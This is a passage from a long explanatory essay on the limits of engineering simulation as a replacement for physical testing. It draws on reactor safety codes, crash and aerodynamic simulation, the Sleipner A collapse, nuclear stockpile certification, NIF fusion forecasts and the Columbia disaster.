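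*ACRS Comments on Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty Methodology* (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1987) accepted the method but pointed out that it relied substantially on engineering judgement because full-scale data were lacking. The results also depended on the competence of whoever ran the code. One member, Harold Lewis, argued that varying the inputs shows how sensitive the answer is to them, but that the resulting spread is not a statistical uncertainty, because nobody has drawn a random sample from anything. Lewis seems right. The group treated all values in a range as equally likely because the literature offered no better distribution, and a different choice would have moved the 95% value. The decision hardly depends on this because the 95% value is so far below the limit, but the objection would have been decisive if the value had been close to the limit, at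 2150°F.

### What the years bought

The revised rule took effect in October 1988, almost eighteen years after the first surprising Semiscale result. Companies could keep using Appendix K or submit a realistic calculation with its uncertainty. They also had to report within 30 days any errors or changes that together shifted the computed peak temperature by more than 50°F. They had to add up the sizes of the shifts, ignoring their signs, so that two large mistakes in opposite directions could not cancel out.

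From then on, the codes saved work. The NRC expected to need about one staff-year to review each general model, and very little time for each plant that used it. Nobody had to build another LOFT for a new fuel design. But these savings came after the experiments and applied to the kinds of accident the experiments had covered. When the NRC approved the rule, it had not yet fully demonstrated its own method for small leaks, and some reviewers doubted that a full demonstration would succeed.

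Known equations let engineers use a 1/50-scale reactor, and a full-size vessel without a core, to predict an accident in a plant they could never test. It is hard to see how they could have done that with fitted curves alone. But the equations were evidently not enough to make the work quick, because the time went into the fitted parts of the simulation. Construction delays, annual budgets and the wait for large test vessels determined how fast the work went, and faster computers would have helped little. By 1984, development of the codes had also become much slower and more expensive than planned.

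The expected benefits were mainly financial. The NRC estimated that a plant able to raise its power by 5% under the new rule would save between $18 million and $127 million over its remaining life. It noted that the rule might also improve safety, for example by allowing fuel arrangements that reduce radiation damage to the reactor vessel wall, but that owners could cut back on emergency equipment. Overall, it judged that a large pipe break is so improbable that the choice between the two calculation methods would make little difference to public risk.

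## Measuring how much testing simulation replaced: car crashes and aircraft wings

Reactor engineers could not count the tests that simulation saved them, because they would never have staged a full-size accident. Carmakers do crash cars, and aircraft manufacturers do test model wings in wind tunnels, so their test counts before and after they adopted simulation can be compared. Other measures are the number of months simulation cut from the design schedule and the number of faults engineers found before building anything. Companies have published a few figures for tests and prototypes, fewer for months saved, and almost none for faults.

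### How a computer crashes a car

The usual technique is the finite element method. Engineers divide the car's structure into a mesh of small elements, mostly flat patches of sheet metal, which meet at corner points called nodes. The computer stores a mass, a position and a velocity for every node, and then repeats one cycle:

1. From the positions of the nodes, work out how far each element has stretched, sheared or bent.
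2. Apply the material law, a rule that gives the stress in the element for that deformation. Steel springs back from a small strain but stays bent after a large one.
3. Convert the stresses into forces on the nodes.
4. Find the places where one surface has passed through another, and push them apart. This step is called contact, and without it the bonnet would slide through the engine.
5. Add up the forces on each node, divide by its mass to get its acceleration, and move it forward by one small step in time.

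In symbols, step 5 is

a = (f_contact + f_external − f_internal) / m

v_new = v_old + a·Δt

x_new = x_old + v_new·Δt

The first line is Newton's second law, the governing equation. The material law and the friction between touching surfaces are fitted, and laboratories can calibrate them on small samples.

The time step has to be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element, or the calculation becomes unstable. Sound travels through steel at about 5 kilometres per second, so an element 5 millimetres wide allows a step of about one microsecond. A crash lasts roughly a tenth of a second, so simulating one takes about 100,000 steps. Halving the width of the elements in a metal sheet requires four times as many elements and twice as many steps, or eight times the work.

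### From bombs to the Volkswagen Polo

Newton's law was known long before computers could use it to simulate a car crash. In 1976 John Hallquist, an engineer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote a 5,000-line program called DYNA3D. According to LLNL's *Big Ideas Labs Looks at DYNA3D* (2024), it was written to analyse bombs dropped from the B-1 aircraft. d3VIEW's *The History of LS-DYNA* (2007), a presentation on the program's commercial successor, dates DYNA3D's first full-vehicle model, which had 3,439 elements, to 1986. The software company ESI Group says that in the same year it simulated the frontal crash of a Volkswagen Polo overnight. Engineers could then change the design in the morning and have a new result the next day.

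By 2005 a typical model had up to 1.5 million elements, over 400 times as many as in 1986. If all of the added elements went into dividing the sheet metal more finely, the computation per simulated crash rose about 9,000-fold. But faster computers do not supply material laws, and non-steel parts remained hard to simulate. d3VIEW's presentation repeats a 1999 complaint that engineers lacked suitable material laws for plastics and foams, and adds that many such problems remained and that failing spot welds were a current one.

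Faster computers haven't made crash simulations finish sooner either. BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026) puts a complex crash simulation at around 30 hours on roughly 300 processors, longer than the Polo simulation took. Carmakers have used the extra computing power to add detail and run more simulations, and BMW ran about 90,000 for its latest 7 Series.

That figure doesn't mean simulation saved 90,000 crash tests, since no company would ever have wrecked so many cars. The disappearance of a stage of development is better evidence. Carmakers used to build prototypes with cheap, temporary "soft" tools before paying for the hardened tools of series production. Dassault Systèmes (2020), which sells simulation software, reports that BMW skipped the soft-tool stage for the 6 Series Gran Coupé and that crash tests of early production cars closely matched the predictions. A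 vendor's report of success with one car is weak evidence on its own, but an account on iMechanica, a website for mechanics researchers, describes the same change at BMW and its drawbacks. The first physical results now arrive after the production tools exist, when design changes are extremely expensive, and there are no earlier tests to calibrate the simulation.

At Volkswagen the saving seems to have been smaller. ESI Group's *VW to Eliminate Prototypes from Crash Testing* reports that only "some prototypes have been saved over the years", while the number of crash scenarios grew. This may still have been good for safety, because a carmaker that uses what it saves to check more kinds of crash learns more, even though its schedule and prototype count barely reflect it. Spethmann, Thomke and Herstatt (2006), in *The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive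 R&D*, likewise distinguish the changes that raised productivity from those that improved engineers' problem-solving.

### Virtual tests that must match physical ones

BMW announced in February 2026 that the German vehicle authority now accepts its simulations as legal proof in place of certain physical crash tests, after technical inspectors audited the method. BMW does not say how many tests the simulations replaced.

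The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, is stricter. Under its *Crash Protection Virtual Testing* protocol, a manufacturer must submit its simulation results at least two weeks before the matching physical tests, so it cannot adjust the model to fit them. *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, by Klug, Ressi and colleagues, describes the procedure and its first trials. The manufacturer simulates frontal impacts at 35, 50 and 56 kilometres per hour with dummies of a small woman, an average man and a large man, and may not change the vehicle model between simulations. A laboratory then reproduces two of the cases with real dummies in a bare body shell on a sled. If the measured curves of force and acceleration match the simulated ones closely enough, the other simulations can count towards the rating.

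In the trials, the acceleration curves generally agreed well, scoring above 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The injury measures agreed less well in places, and the largest gaps for the upper body were in the head injury criterion. This is partly because the criterion rises with about the 2.5th power of the head's acceleration, so a 10% error in acceleration becomes an error of about 27% in the number used for the rating.

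The simulations were less accurate for the lower legs. In one car they greatly overestimated a measure of shin injury, and in the other they greatly underestimated it for one dummy, so no single correction would have fixed both. Repeated physical tests also gave different results in some cases. Klug and colleagues could not tell how much of the error came from the dummies, the dummy models or the car models. Euro NCAP has left the lower legs out of the virtual assessment for now.

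Manufacturers currently know in advance which frontal cases the laboratory will reproduce, and could tune their models to those. Euro NCAP is introducing random selection for side impacts in 2026 and expects to do so for frontal impacts by 2029. The sled's body shell also does not crumple, so the sled tests how the seat belts and airbags restrain the dummy but not how the car crumples, and Euro NCAP still crashes whole cars to test that. In Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection* (2026), sled and virtual tests together are worth 10 of the 40 points for frontal impact, and full-scale crashes are worth the other 30.

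Simulations of human bodies will be harder to accept as evidence in safety testing, because researchers can't check them against crash tests on living people. Euro NCAP's *Human Body Model Simulations in Frontal Impacts* (2026) collects results from these simulations for research only.

### Fewer deaths, for many reasons

None of this measures how many lives simulation saved. By US government figures, road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 2.5 in 1986, when full-car simulation was just beginning. They fell to about 1.15 by 2009 and were still about 1.1 in 2019. The rate more than halved in twenty years without crash simulation and took slightly longer to halve again with it, so the decline did not visibly speed up. This doesn't show that simulation was useless, because the easier improvements probably came first.

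Seat belts account for much of the later fall. In 1984, when New York passed the first American state law requiring adults to wear them, about one front-seat occupant in seven did, and by 2019 nine in ten did. A belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45%, so this change alone would have reduced front-seat deaths by roughly a third. Laws against drunk driving, safer roads and better emergency medicine also contributed.

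The remainder doesn't measure simulation's contribution either. Engineers used simulation to design better belts, airbags and crumple zones, so the figures for those devices already include some of its benefit. They would have developed the devices more slowly without it. We would need to know how much more slowly, but there is no car industry without computers to compare with.

### Seventy-seven wings, then eleven

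Aviation has a better count of physical tests. In *Testimony of Michael Garrett* (2006), Boeing's director of airplane performance told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767 in 1980, and 11 for the 787 twenty-five years later. The 11 wings also took fewer people and less time to design, and their wind tunnel results matched the calculations.

Boeing has given different starting figures, with "more than 50" wing configurations for the 767 (Boeing, 2003) and as many as 60 wings on past aircraft (Boeing, 2004). The company may have been counting different things, since a single wing can have several configurations. The number fell by a factor of four or five from the lowest figure, and by a factor of seven from Garrett's.

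The cause of the reduction is less certain. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008) lists three sources of the aircraft's aerodynamic design: computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which is the simulation of flowing air or liquid, lessons from earlier aircraft, and an "extensive" wind tunnel programme. Some of the reduction probably came from twenty-five years of experience. But Ball, a chief engineer at Boeing, also remarks that in 1980 the industry "had the equations, not the hardware". If that is right, wing design is close to an ideal case of simulation replacing physical tests. The equations for airflow were old, computers became fast enough to solve useful versions of them, and the number of physical trials fell.

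Testing fewer wings did not bring the 787 to market sooner, however. Boeing delivered the first one in 2011, more than three years late, largely because of trouble with suppliers and assembly. The number of wings tested also mostly reflects the search for a shape that cruises efficiently. It is a poor measure of safety, which depends more on how the aircraft behaves near its limits. Garrett admitted that some flight conditions could not be simulated very well and would still need significant wind tunnel testing.

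### Why stall is still hard to calculate

The most important of these edges is stall. Air next to a wing moves slowly because of friction. Towards the rear of the upper surface the pressure rises, which slows this layer further. If the wing tilts up too steeply, the slow air stops and reverses, and the flow separates from the surface. Lift then drops. The greatest lift a wing can produce sets the aircraft's lowest safe speed:

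v_stall = √(2W / (ρ·S·C_Lmax))

where W is the aircraft's weight, ρ the density of the air, S the wing's area and C_Lmax its maximum lift coefficient. Overestimating C_Lmax by 5% makes the stall speed look about 2.5% lower than it is.

The governing equations hold in separated flow as well as in smooth flow. But the air is turbulent, and no computer can follow every eddy around an airliner, so engineers usually solve for the average flow. Write each component of the air's velocity as an average plus a fluctuation, u = ū + u′ and v = v̄ + v′. The equations contain the product of u and v, and its average is

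⟨uv⟩ = ū·v̄ + ⟨u′v′⟩

The last term describes how eddies carry momentum through the air, and the averaged equations do not supply it. Engineers fill the gap with a fitted part, commonly

−⟨u′v′⟩ ≈ ν_t · ∂ū/∂y

where y is the distance from the surface and ν_t, the eddy viscosity, comes from a turbulence model with calibrated constants. In cruise, when the air stays attached to most of the wing, moderate errors in ν_t do little harm. Near stall they decide the outcome, because the eddies bring fast air down to the slow layer and keep it moving. Too much mixing in the model makes the wing stall late, and too little makes it stall early. *Predicting the onset of airfoil stall in transitional and turbulent flows* (2026) tests a correction that lowers ν_t where separation threatens. It improved the predicted lift just after stall, but in one case the simulated wing stalled about two degrees too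 early.

*High-Lift Prediction Workshops* (Rumsey, 2024) reviews a series of workshops, held since 2010, where researchers compare their simulation codes with the same wind tunnel data. The simulation results agree fairly well at low angles of attack but scatter widely near maximum lift. In 2017 some simulations came close to the measured lift, typically because they predicted too much flow separation towards the wing tip and too little near the root, and the two errors cancelled. Checking only the total lift would not have revealed these errors.

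The organisers also checked whether each code implemented the turbulence model correctly. In 2017 only 6 of 19 codes clearly passed. In 2022 all but two submissions did, yet the results still varied widely near stall, so coding mistakes were not the main problem. Rumsey suggests that much finer meshes might bring the results closer together, though they could then agree and still be wrong if the turbulence model is at fault.

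Wall-modelled large-eddy simulation, which needs more computation, computes the large eddies and keeps fitted parts for the smallest ones and for the air next to the surface. NASA aimed to predict maximum lift to within 5%. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports significant progress, but also that the method still predicts flow separation on wing flaps poorly. No one had shown that it could predict a representative design not already used for validation. Several groups had refined their methods on one shared aircraft shape, so their success on that shape is partly due to calibration. *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025) tested a machine-learned model of the air near the surface on the same shape, and its results also departed from the data near and beyond stall.

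### What regulators let calculation replace

Aircraft makers would like to replace some certification flights with simulation, which they call certification by analysis, partly because the flights can be dangerous. In the magazine Aerospace America, Keith Button describes a Gulfstream G650 that took off in April 2011 to gather certification data with one engine at idle. It stalled near the ground, at a lower angle than Gulfstream had predicted, and all four people aboard died. But simulation is least ready to replace some of the tests that most need replacing.

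Aircraft certification still rests fundamentally on physical testing, according to *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (2025), by Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, whose group includes engineers from Boeing, Airbus and NASA. The exceptions are modest. Since the early 2000s, manufacturers have certified large antenna housings on top of existing aircraft by analysis, and regulators have accepted flow calculations as evidence that a housing will not cause dangerous vibration. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads*, a European rule, generally requires flight tests to validate the methods used to determine the forces on a new type of aircraft in flight. If a design resembles an approved one in shape and size, calculations validated in a wind tunnel and backed by earlier flight tests may be enough.

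### Sleipner A: the right equations, solved badly

Calculations of stall fail because parts of them are fitted to data. The Sleipner A oil platform, by contrast, sank because of a mistake in solving equations that nobody disputed. Its base was a concrete structure of 24 hollow cells, floating in a Norwegian fjord. In August 1991, the builders were lowering the base in the water so that they could attach the deck when a cell wall gave way and the base sank. Nobody was hurt, but NAFEMS (2016), an association for engineering simulation, puts the loss at about $700 million.

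The wall failed at a tricell, a small triangular space between neighbouring cells. The designers had used linear elasticity, in which stress is proportional to strain, and had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements, which were too coarse and badly shaped at the tricells. According to SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that investigated the loss, the calculation understated the shear stress there by 47%, so the real stress was almost twice what the designers believed. NAFEMS gives a figure of about 45% for the shear force. The designers could not have guarded against such errors by making every wall much thicker, because the base had to float.

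Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* reports that, besides the calculation, the platform's owner blamed badly arranged reinforcement and the failure to design the tricell joint separately. These errors were connected, because Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the wall had no stirrups, the steel bars that resist shear, as a result of the low computed load. Extending the stirrups further up, or making certain other bars half a metre longer, would have let the tricell withstand about 20 metres more water.

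A pencil would have been enough to raise the alarm. If water presses evenly on a wall held at both ends, each end must carry half the force, whatever the wall is made of:

V = p·L / 2

where V is the shear force per metre of height, p the pressure and L the distance between the supports. At a depth of 60 metres, p is about 0.6 meganewtons per square metre. If the wall spans 4 metres and nothing pushes back from the other side, V is 1.2 meganewtons per metre. (These are round numbers, not the platform's actual dimensions.) A computer result of 0.64 would be 47% too low, and no refinement of the material law could explain the difference.

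Engineers could also have caught the mistake on the computer by repeating the calculation with smaller elements around the tricells and seeing the shear force rise. Or they could have used the forces at the nodes. NAFEMS, in an exercise based on the accident, points out that these forces balance the applied load, whereas the stresses inside the elements balance it only approximately until the mesh is fine. The same coarse run may therefore have been enough for a much better estimate of the shear force.

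Afterwards the builder paid for a full-scale trial of eight test sections. The trial confirmed the cause, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) recommends closer coordination between preliminary design and the large computer analysis. It also recommends that teaching put more emphasis on basic structural mechanics, so that engineers can recognise an impossible answer.

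## Checking how far a prediction goes beyond the tests: nuclear weapons, laser fusion and the shuttle Columbia

After Sleipner A sank, its builder could pay for a full-scale trial to confirm the cause. American nuclear weapons designers could no longer run full-scale tests after the United States stopped underground test explosions in 1992. They still had to judge whether ageing warheads would work, so they came to rely on simulation and needed a way to state how wrong each prediction might be.

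### Certifying weapons without exploding them

Every year the directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories write to the Secretary of Energy to state whether the country's nuclear weapons are safe and reliable, and whether it needs to resume testing. In 2008 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described what supports these letters. The laboratories rely on records of just over a thousand nuclear tests, new experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, the judgement of their designers, and simulation codes that they had by then been developing for 65 years. Analysts adjust many parts of these codes until the results match selected past tests.

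Since 2001 the laboratories have organised this work around comparing margins with uncertainties. They divide the explosion into a chain of steps and find the threshold that each step must reach for the weapon to work. The margin, M, is the distance between the expected value and the threshold. The uncertainty, U, covers possible errors in both. The laboratories then calculate the ratio M/U.

The National Academies illustrate this with a detonator. Experiments show that it needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. Then

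M = 150 − 100 = 50 volts

U = 10 + 5 = 15 volts

M/U = 50/15 ≈ 3.3

Even in the worst case, the detonator receives 140 volts and needs 105. If the firing system ages until it supplies only 125 volts, and engineers know this figure only to within 15 volts, M falls to 25, U rises to 20, and the ratio drops to 1.25. The detonator should still fire, but with only 5 volts to spare in the worst case, and at a ratio of 1 it would have none to spare.

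Technicians can measure all these numbers by firing many detonators. They can't do this for the nuclear steps, so the laboratories have to get much of both M and U from the codes. The many old tests are of limited help because the testers rarely ran a weapon close to the point of failure. The new experiments cover only a small part of the conditions in a nuclear explosion. To estimate U, analysts run the codes many times with different inputs, often assuming that a real weapon is as sensitive to each input as the simulated one. In 2007 a senior manager at Sandia told the National Academies that quantifying the uncertainties was still a goal.

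As with the reactor codes, U leaves out any phenomenon that nobody has thought of. A high ratio gives some protection against such surprises, but nobody can calculate how much.

The predictions are credible largely because the weapons have stayed close to designs that were exploded in tests. The agency responsible for the weapons worried that small changes from repeated refurbishment would add up, taking warheads further from the tested versions. It proposed a replacement warhead with larger margins, which designers could get by relaxing the limits on size and weight. Congress refused to fund it in 2008.

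National Academies reviewers noted that Sandia can often check its models with tests of full systems, but Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the nuclear part, cannot. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, also pointed out that the testing moratorium rules out direct experimental verification. The programme shows that a government will rely on such predictions for decades, but its record doesn't directly show how accurate they are.

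### Laser fusion: codes under new conditions

Livermore also runs the National Ignition Facility (NIF), where experiments can show that its codes are wrong. The NIF experiments show how well physics codes predict outside familiar conditions, although ignition is not a safety question.

NIF fires 192 laser beams into a hohlraum, a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The heated walls give off X-rays, which blast away the outer layer of a small capsule inside. The recoil drives the rest of the capsule inwards and squeezes a frozen layer of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. If the centre becomes hot and dense enough, the nuclei fuse, and the particles they release heat the surrounding fuel and cause more fusion. At NIF, ignition means fusion releases more energy than the laser delivered to the target.

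The codes solve established equations for the motion of the material, the radiation and the nuclear reactions. But *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* reports that physicists set the specifications without fully understanding the physics of ignition or knowing all the material properties. The physicists planned their experiments to remove these uncertainties step by step.

The campaign ended in September 2012. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Campaign Program Completion Report* (2012), the team completed 84 of its 86 main milestones. The two it missed were ignition and a limited amount of self-heating. The pressure in the hot centre was about 40% of the goal. The best shots released about 2.5 kilojoules of fusion energy, less than 0.2% of the laser energy typically delivered.

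The codes had predicted ignition, or at least substantial self-heating, for these designs. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised outside reviewers' judgement that the gap between these predictions and the results left the codes "of limited utility" for choosing the next experiments. This was a serious problem because NIF could run only a few experiments and needed the codes' predictions to choose them well.

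Clark, Hinkel and colleagues (2012), in *Detailed Implosion Modeling of DT-Layered Experiments on the National Ignition Facility*, report that measured yields were usually a fifth to a tenth of the simulated ones. To find out why, they re-simulated seven shots using the measured roughness of each capsule and its fuel, and adjusted the strength of the X-rays until the simulated capsule moved like the real one. The simulations then matched the timing and compression, largely because the modellers had tuned them to, and came fairly close on the size of the hot centre. But the real shots still averaged only 16% of the simulated yield, or 8% when the simulation included self-heating.

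Clark and colleagues adjusted the X-rays to compensate for any physics of the hohlraum or capsule that the codes got wrong, and did not claim that the adjusted X-rays were the real ones. As in the spring and damper example, a model tuned to the measured outputs could still be wrong about the quantity of interest.

### What the codes got wrong

One fault was in how the simulations treated the X-rays that reached the capsule. Crandall reports that modellers had needed a correction of up to 60%, which varied during the laser pulse. Shortly before the review, an improved equation of state for the capsule's outer layer reduced the correction to about 20%. An equation of state relates a material's pressure to its density and temperature. At these extremes it is fitted, so the improvement came from a fitted part of the simulation and not from the conservation laws.

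Material from the capsule also mixed into the fuel and cooled it. The yield fell sharply once the capsule imploded faster than about 300 kilometres per second, but the design called for 370. Neutron detectors suggested that the compressed fuel was lopsided, although X-ray images of the hot centre did not show it.

The simulations also left out details too small for the computers to resolve, such as bumps on the capsule and specks of dust. Most assumed the implosion was symmetrical around an axis, which rules out many real defects. Clark and colleagues ran one fully three-dimensional simulation, with 100 million cells, at half the usual resolution. It took two million processor-hours and came closer to several measurements, but its predicted yield was still much too high.

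The most instructive error concerned the "tent", a thin plastic film that holds the capsule in place. The modellers represented it by making the capsule slightly thicker where the film touches it. In finer simulations, this had seemed adequate, and the tent had barely changed the final shape.

Later simulations contradicted that judgement. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces pages from a 2016 paper by Clark and others, which simulated one shot from March 2012. Taken separately, the tent reduced the yield 15-fold, uneven X-rays about 8-fold, and surface roughness 5-fold. A three-dimensional simulation with all the flaws reduced it about 50-fold, to within roughly 40% of the measured value. The most damaging flaw in that shot was therefore the tent, which the modellers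 had already considered and dismissed because of other simulations.

This explanation came four years after the shot, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. Which flaws matter most also depends on the design. In a September 2013 shot with a different laser pulse, uneven X-rays did the most damage, and the tent mattered much less.

### Ten years of experiments

Kustowski and colleagues list the changes that led to ignition:

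| Date | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Laser pulse reshaped for a more stable implosion | Self-heating |
| 2017 | Diamond capsules, less gas in the hohlraum, shorter pulse | Self-heating with better control of symmetry |
| Late 2020 | Larger capsule relative to the hohlraum | Burning plasma, in which self-heating is the main source of heat |
| August 2021 | More efficient hohlraum and improved implosion | 1.35 megajoules from a 1.9-megajoule laser pulse |
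| December 2022 | 2.05-megajoule pulse and slightly thicker capsule | 3.15 megajoules, the first ignition |

The first of these changes, the new pulse, came before the codes were accurate. It compressed the fuel less but made the implosion less sensitive to the flaws that the codes handled badly. When a model is unreliable, engineers can often give up some performance for a design in which the model's errors matter less.

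NIF runs about ten full-scale fuel experiments a year, or roughly a hundred a decade. As with reactor cooling, the equations were known from the beginning, but the pace of progress depended in large part on the experiments.

The August 2021 shot came close to ignition, but attempts to repeat it fell short. Kustowski and colleagues attribute this to the design's extreme sensitivity to small variations in the capsules and in the laser's energy delivery. In the terms used for warheads, the margin was too small for the uncertainty. The design team, led by Annie Kritcher, responded with a more energetic laser pulse and a thicker capsule that could tolerate more defects. The first shot with these changes, in September 2022, released more than a megajoule.

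### The forecast before the December shot

That same month, in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cognitive Simulation* (2022), the physicist Brian Spears acknowledged that the laboratory's models contained approximations and had shortcomings. Spears's group had been developing a way to learn from past shots how much these shortcomings, and the flaws in real targets, might matter in the next one. Kustowski and colleagues describe the steps:

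1. Run about 30,000 simulations of the capsule, varying eight inputs such as the lopsidedness of the X-rays and the amount of mixing.
2. Train a neural network to reproduce the results. The next step requires about a million evaluations, far too many for the simulation itself.
3. For the August 2021 shot and its repeats, find the combinations of inputs that reproduce the measured yield, temperature, shape and other results.
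4. Combine these into a single distribution that describes how much conditions vary from shot to shot.
5. Run a few dozen simulations of the new design, and retrain the network to fit them.
6. Apply the distribution from step 4 to the new design, and count how often it ignites.

The neural network still depends on the governing equations, because it learned from simulations that solve them. Learned weather models train on decades of past weather, but this group had only a handful of comparable shots and needed physics to make up for the missing data. The main assumption, made in step 6, is that the new design will have the same kinds of flaws, to the same degree, as the old one. This was reasonable because the facility was the same, the capsule was similar and the laser energy had risen by only 8%.

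Published figures for the predicted probability of ignition range from 48% to 74%. The earliest is from the December 2022 press conference that announced the result, where Livermore's director, Kim Budil, said the predictions before the shot had given a "better than 50% chance", according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives 50.2% and reports that the team showed its forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the experiment. Imperial College London's talk abstract, *Predicting fusion ignition*, puts the forecast a week before the shot at around 50%. A year later, Kustowski and colleagues gave 48%.

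The 74% comes from the paper that Spears and colleagues published in Science in 2025. Kelli Humbird, a co-author, told Gizmodo in *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50 to 70%. The forecast made in advance was therefore about 50%. The changes may well have improved the model, but the 74% doesn't count as a prediction because the model was revised after the result was known.

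The single success also does little to show which figure was better. It raises the odds of a model that gave 74% over one that gave 50% by a factor of only about 1.5. Humbird cautioned after the shot that one good prediction does not validate a model. The size of the yield is somewhat better evidence, because it fell within the forecast's 50% probability range, near the upper end. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots at the same laser energy also agreed with the predictions. AIwire (2025) counts seven more ignitions by June 2025, but this count can't test a predicted probability without the number of attempts.

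The comparison between designs seems more reliable than the absolute figures. The laboratory's first account gave the August 2021 design a 17.3% chance of ignition, and Kustowski and colleagues gave it 7%. The new design's chance was higher in both estimates, about three times as high in the first and seven times as high in the second.

FedScoop reports that the designers relied on traditional methods for the design and used machine learning only to predict the outcome. The forecast, made a few days in advance, gave the design they had already chosen a good chance of success.

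### Crater, a formula stretched 400-fold

Physicists can change a fusion design and try again after a disappointing shot, but NASA's engineers had no such chance with the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003. About 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the left wing. The engineers had about two weeks, while Columbia was in orbit, to judge whether the wing could survive re-entry.

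They used a formula called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris penetrates the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives it as

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6))

where p is the depth of the hole, L and d the length and diameter of the projectile, and ρ_P its density. V is the part of its velocity perpendicular to the surface, V* the velocity needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T the strength and density of the tile. Crater descends from a formula of 1966 for the impact of tiny meteoroids on Apollo spacecraft. Engineers later adapted it to tiles and compared it with impact tests.

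For projectiles of the same shape, density and speed, Crater predicts a hole whose depth is proportional to the projectile's diameter. A piece with 400 times the volume is about 7.4 times as wide, so the predicted hole is about 7.4 times as deep. No conservation law guarantees that this proportion holds for larger pieces, and only tests could show whether it does.

The tests had fired pieces of up to 3 cubic inches at single tiles. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed that larger debris could hit the shuttle. Analysts estimated that the foam measured 20 by 10 by 6 inches, or 1,200 cubic inches, which is 400 times the volume of the largest piece tested. A second estimate of 20 by 16 by 6 inches raised the ratio to 640, but the board considered 400 the better figure.

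Checking the formula's inputs one at a time would have made this look less serious. The foam's density, speed and length-to-diameter ratio were all within Crater's stated limits. Only its diameter, at 6 inches, exceeded the limit, which was 2 inches.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile itself, which would have exposed the aluminium beneath to the heat of re-entry. In the small tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made, so the engineers regarded it as "conservative". It also did not account for the dense, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The engineers therefore discounted the prediction and concluded that the foam had probably not penetrated to the shuttle's skin.

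Their second reason had some physical basis. The first relied on the assumption that an error measured on small debris would keep the same direction for debris hundreds of times larger. That assumption is dangerous, because TRAC's error in predicting lost cooling water had changed direction between small vessels and a full-size one. The board considered Crater's precision unknown outside its tested limits.

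The foam had in fact hit the wing's leading edge, which is made of reinforced carbon panels, not tiles. Engineers had a similar formula for these panels, calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would break through, and one projected path had the foam hitting the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not penetrate even at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable, but nobody analysed the panels further, and the team never fully explained its assumptions to the mission's managers.

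Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. That July, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a leading-edge panel. The foam made a hole about 40 centimetres across, and the damage surprised even the testers, as Warwick reported.

Simulations with better foundations existed. The board mentions codes such as Dyna, from the same family that carmakers use to simulate crashes, which could handle a wider range of projectiles. Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this use because comparing their results with tests would take time. Even if approved, they would not have settled the question quickly, because engineers knew little about how this foam and these panels behave in an impact and would first have had to measure it.

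### Signs that a prediction has left its tested range

Some signs that a prediction goes beyond the tests are visible before anyone runs a new experiment. The clearest is an input outside the limits of a fitted part of the model. Analysts should also check combinations of inputs, such as volume, and changes of material or setting. For example, Crater's limits came from tests on single tiles, but the shuttle's tiles cover it in groups.

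An analyst should also be suspicious when someone dismisses an unwelcome result because the model has erred on the safe side before. That record applies only to the conditions in which the model was tested. Evidence that an effect is negligible deserves similar caution if it comes only from other simulations, as it did for the tent.

Other signs appear only once there are measurements. One is a large correction factor that changes over time or between experiments, like the one for NIF's X-rays. Another is wide scatter between supposedly identical experiments, which suggests that the outcome depends on something the model leaves out.

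A third is an adjustment that corrects one output but makes another less accurate. When Clark and colleagues made the simulated capsule five times rougher than the real one, the yield and temperature matched the measurements. But the simulated shell broke apart, and the fuel was less compressed than in the real shot. They thought a further adjustment might make everything agree. Even if it had, several constants adjusted to reproduce one shot would be a poor basis for predicting a different one.

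Weapons laboratories can't get this second kind of warning for a nuclear explosion while testing is suspended. They depend on knowing how much each warhead differs from the tested version, which is why the National Academies stressed the need to document every change to a warhead's nuclear components.

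## Recognising when the dynamics are not understood: fires, groundwater and epidemics

Tests on larger pieces of foam would have shown NASA where its Crater formula stopped working. Testing helps less when an essential process has no reliable law, because what a modeller learns from one case may not hold for the next. Building fires, groundwater and epidemics all have this problem. Each also has some well-established equations, so simulations of them can look as reliable as a car crash simulation.

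### Ten forecasts of one fire

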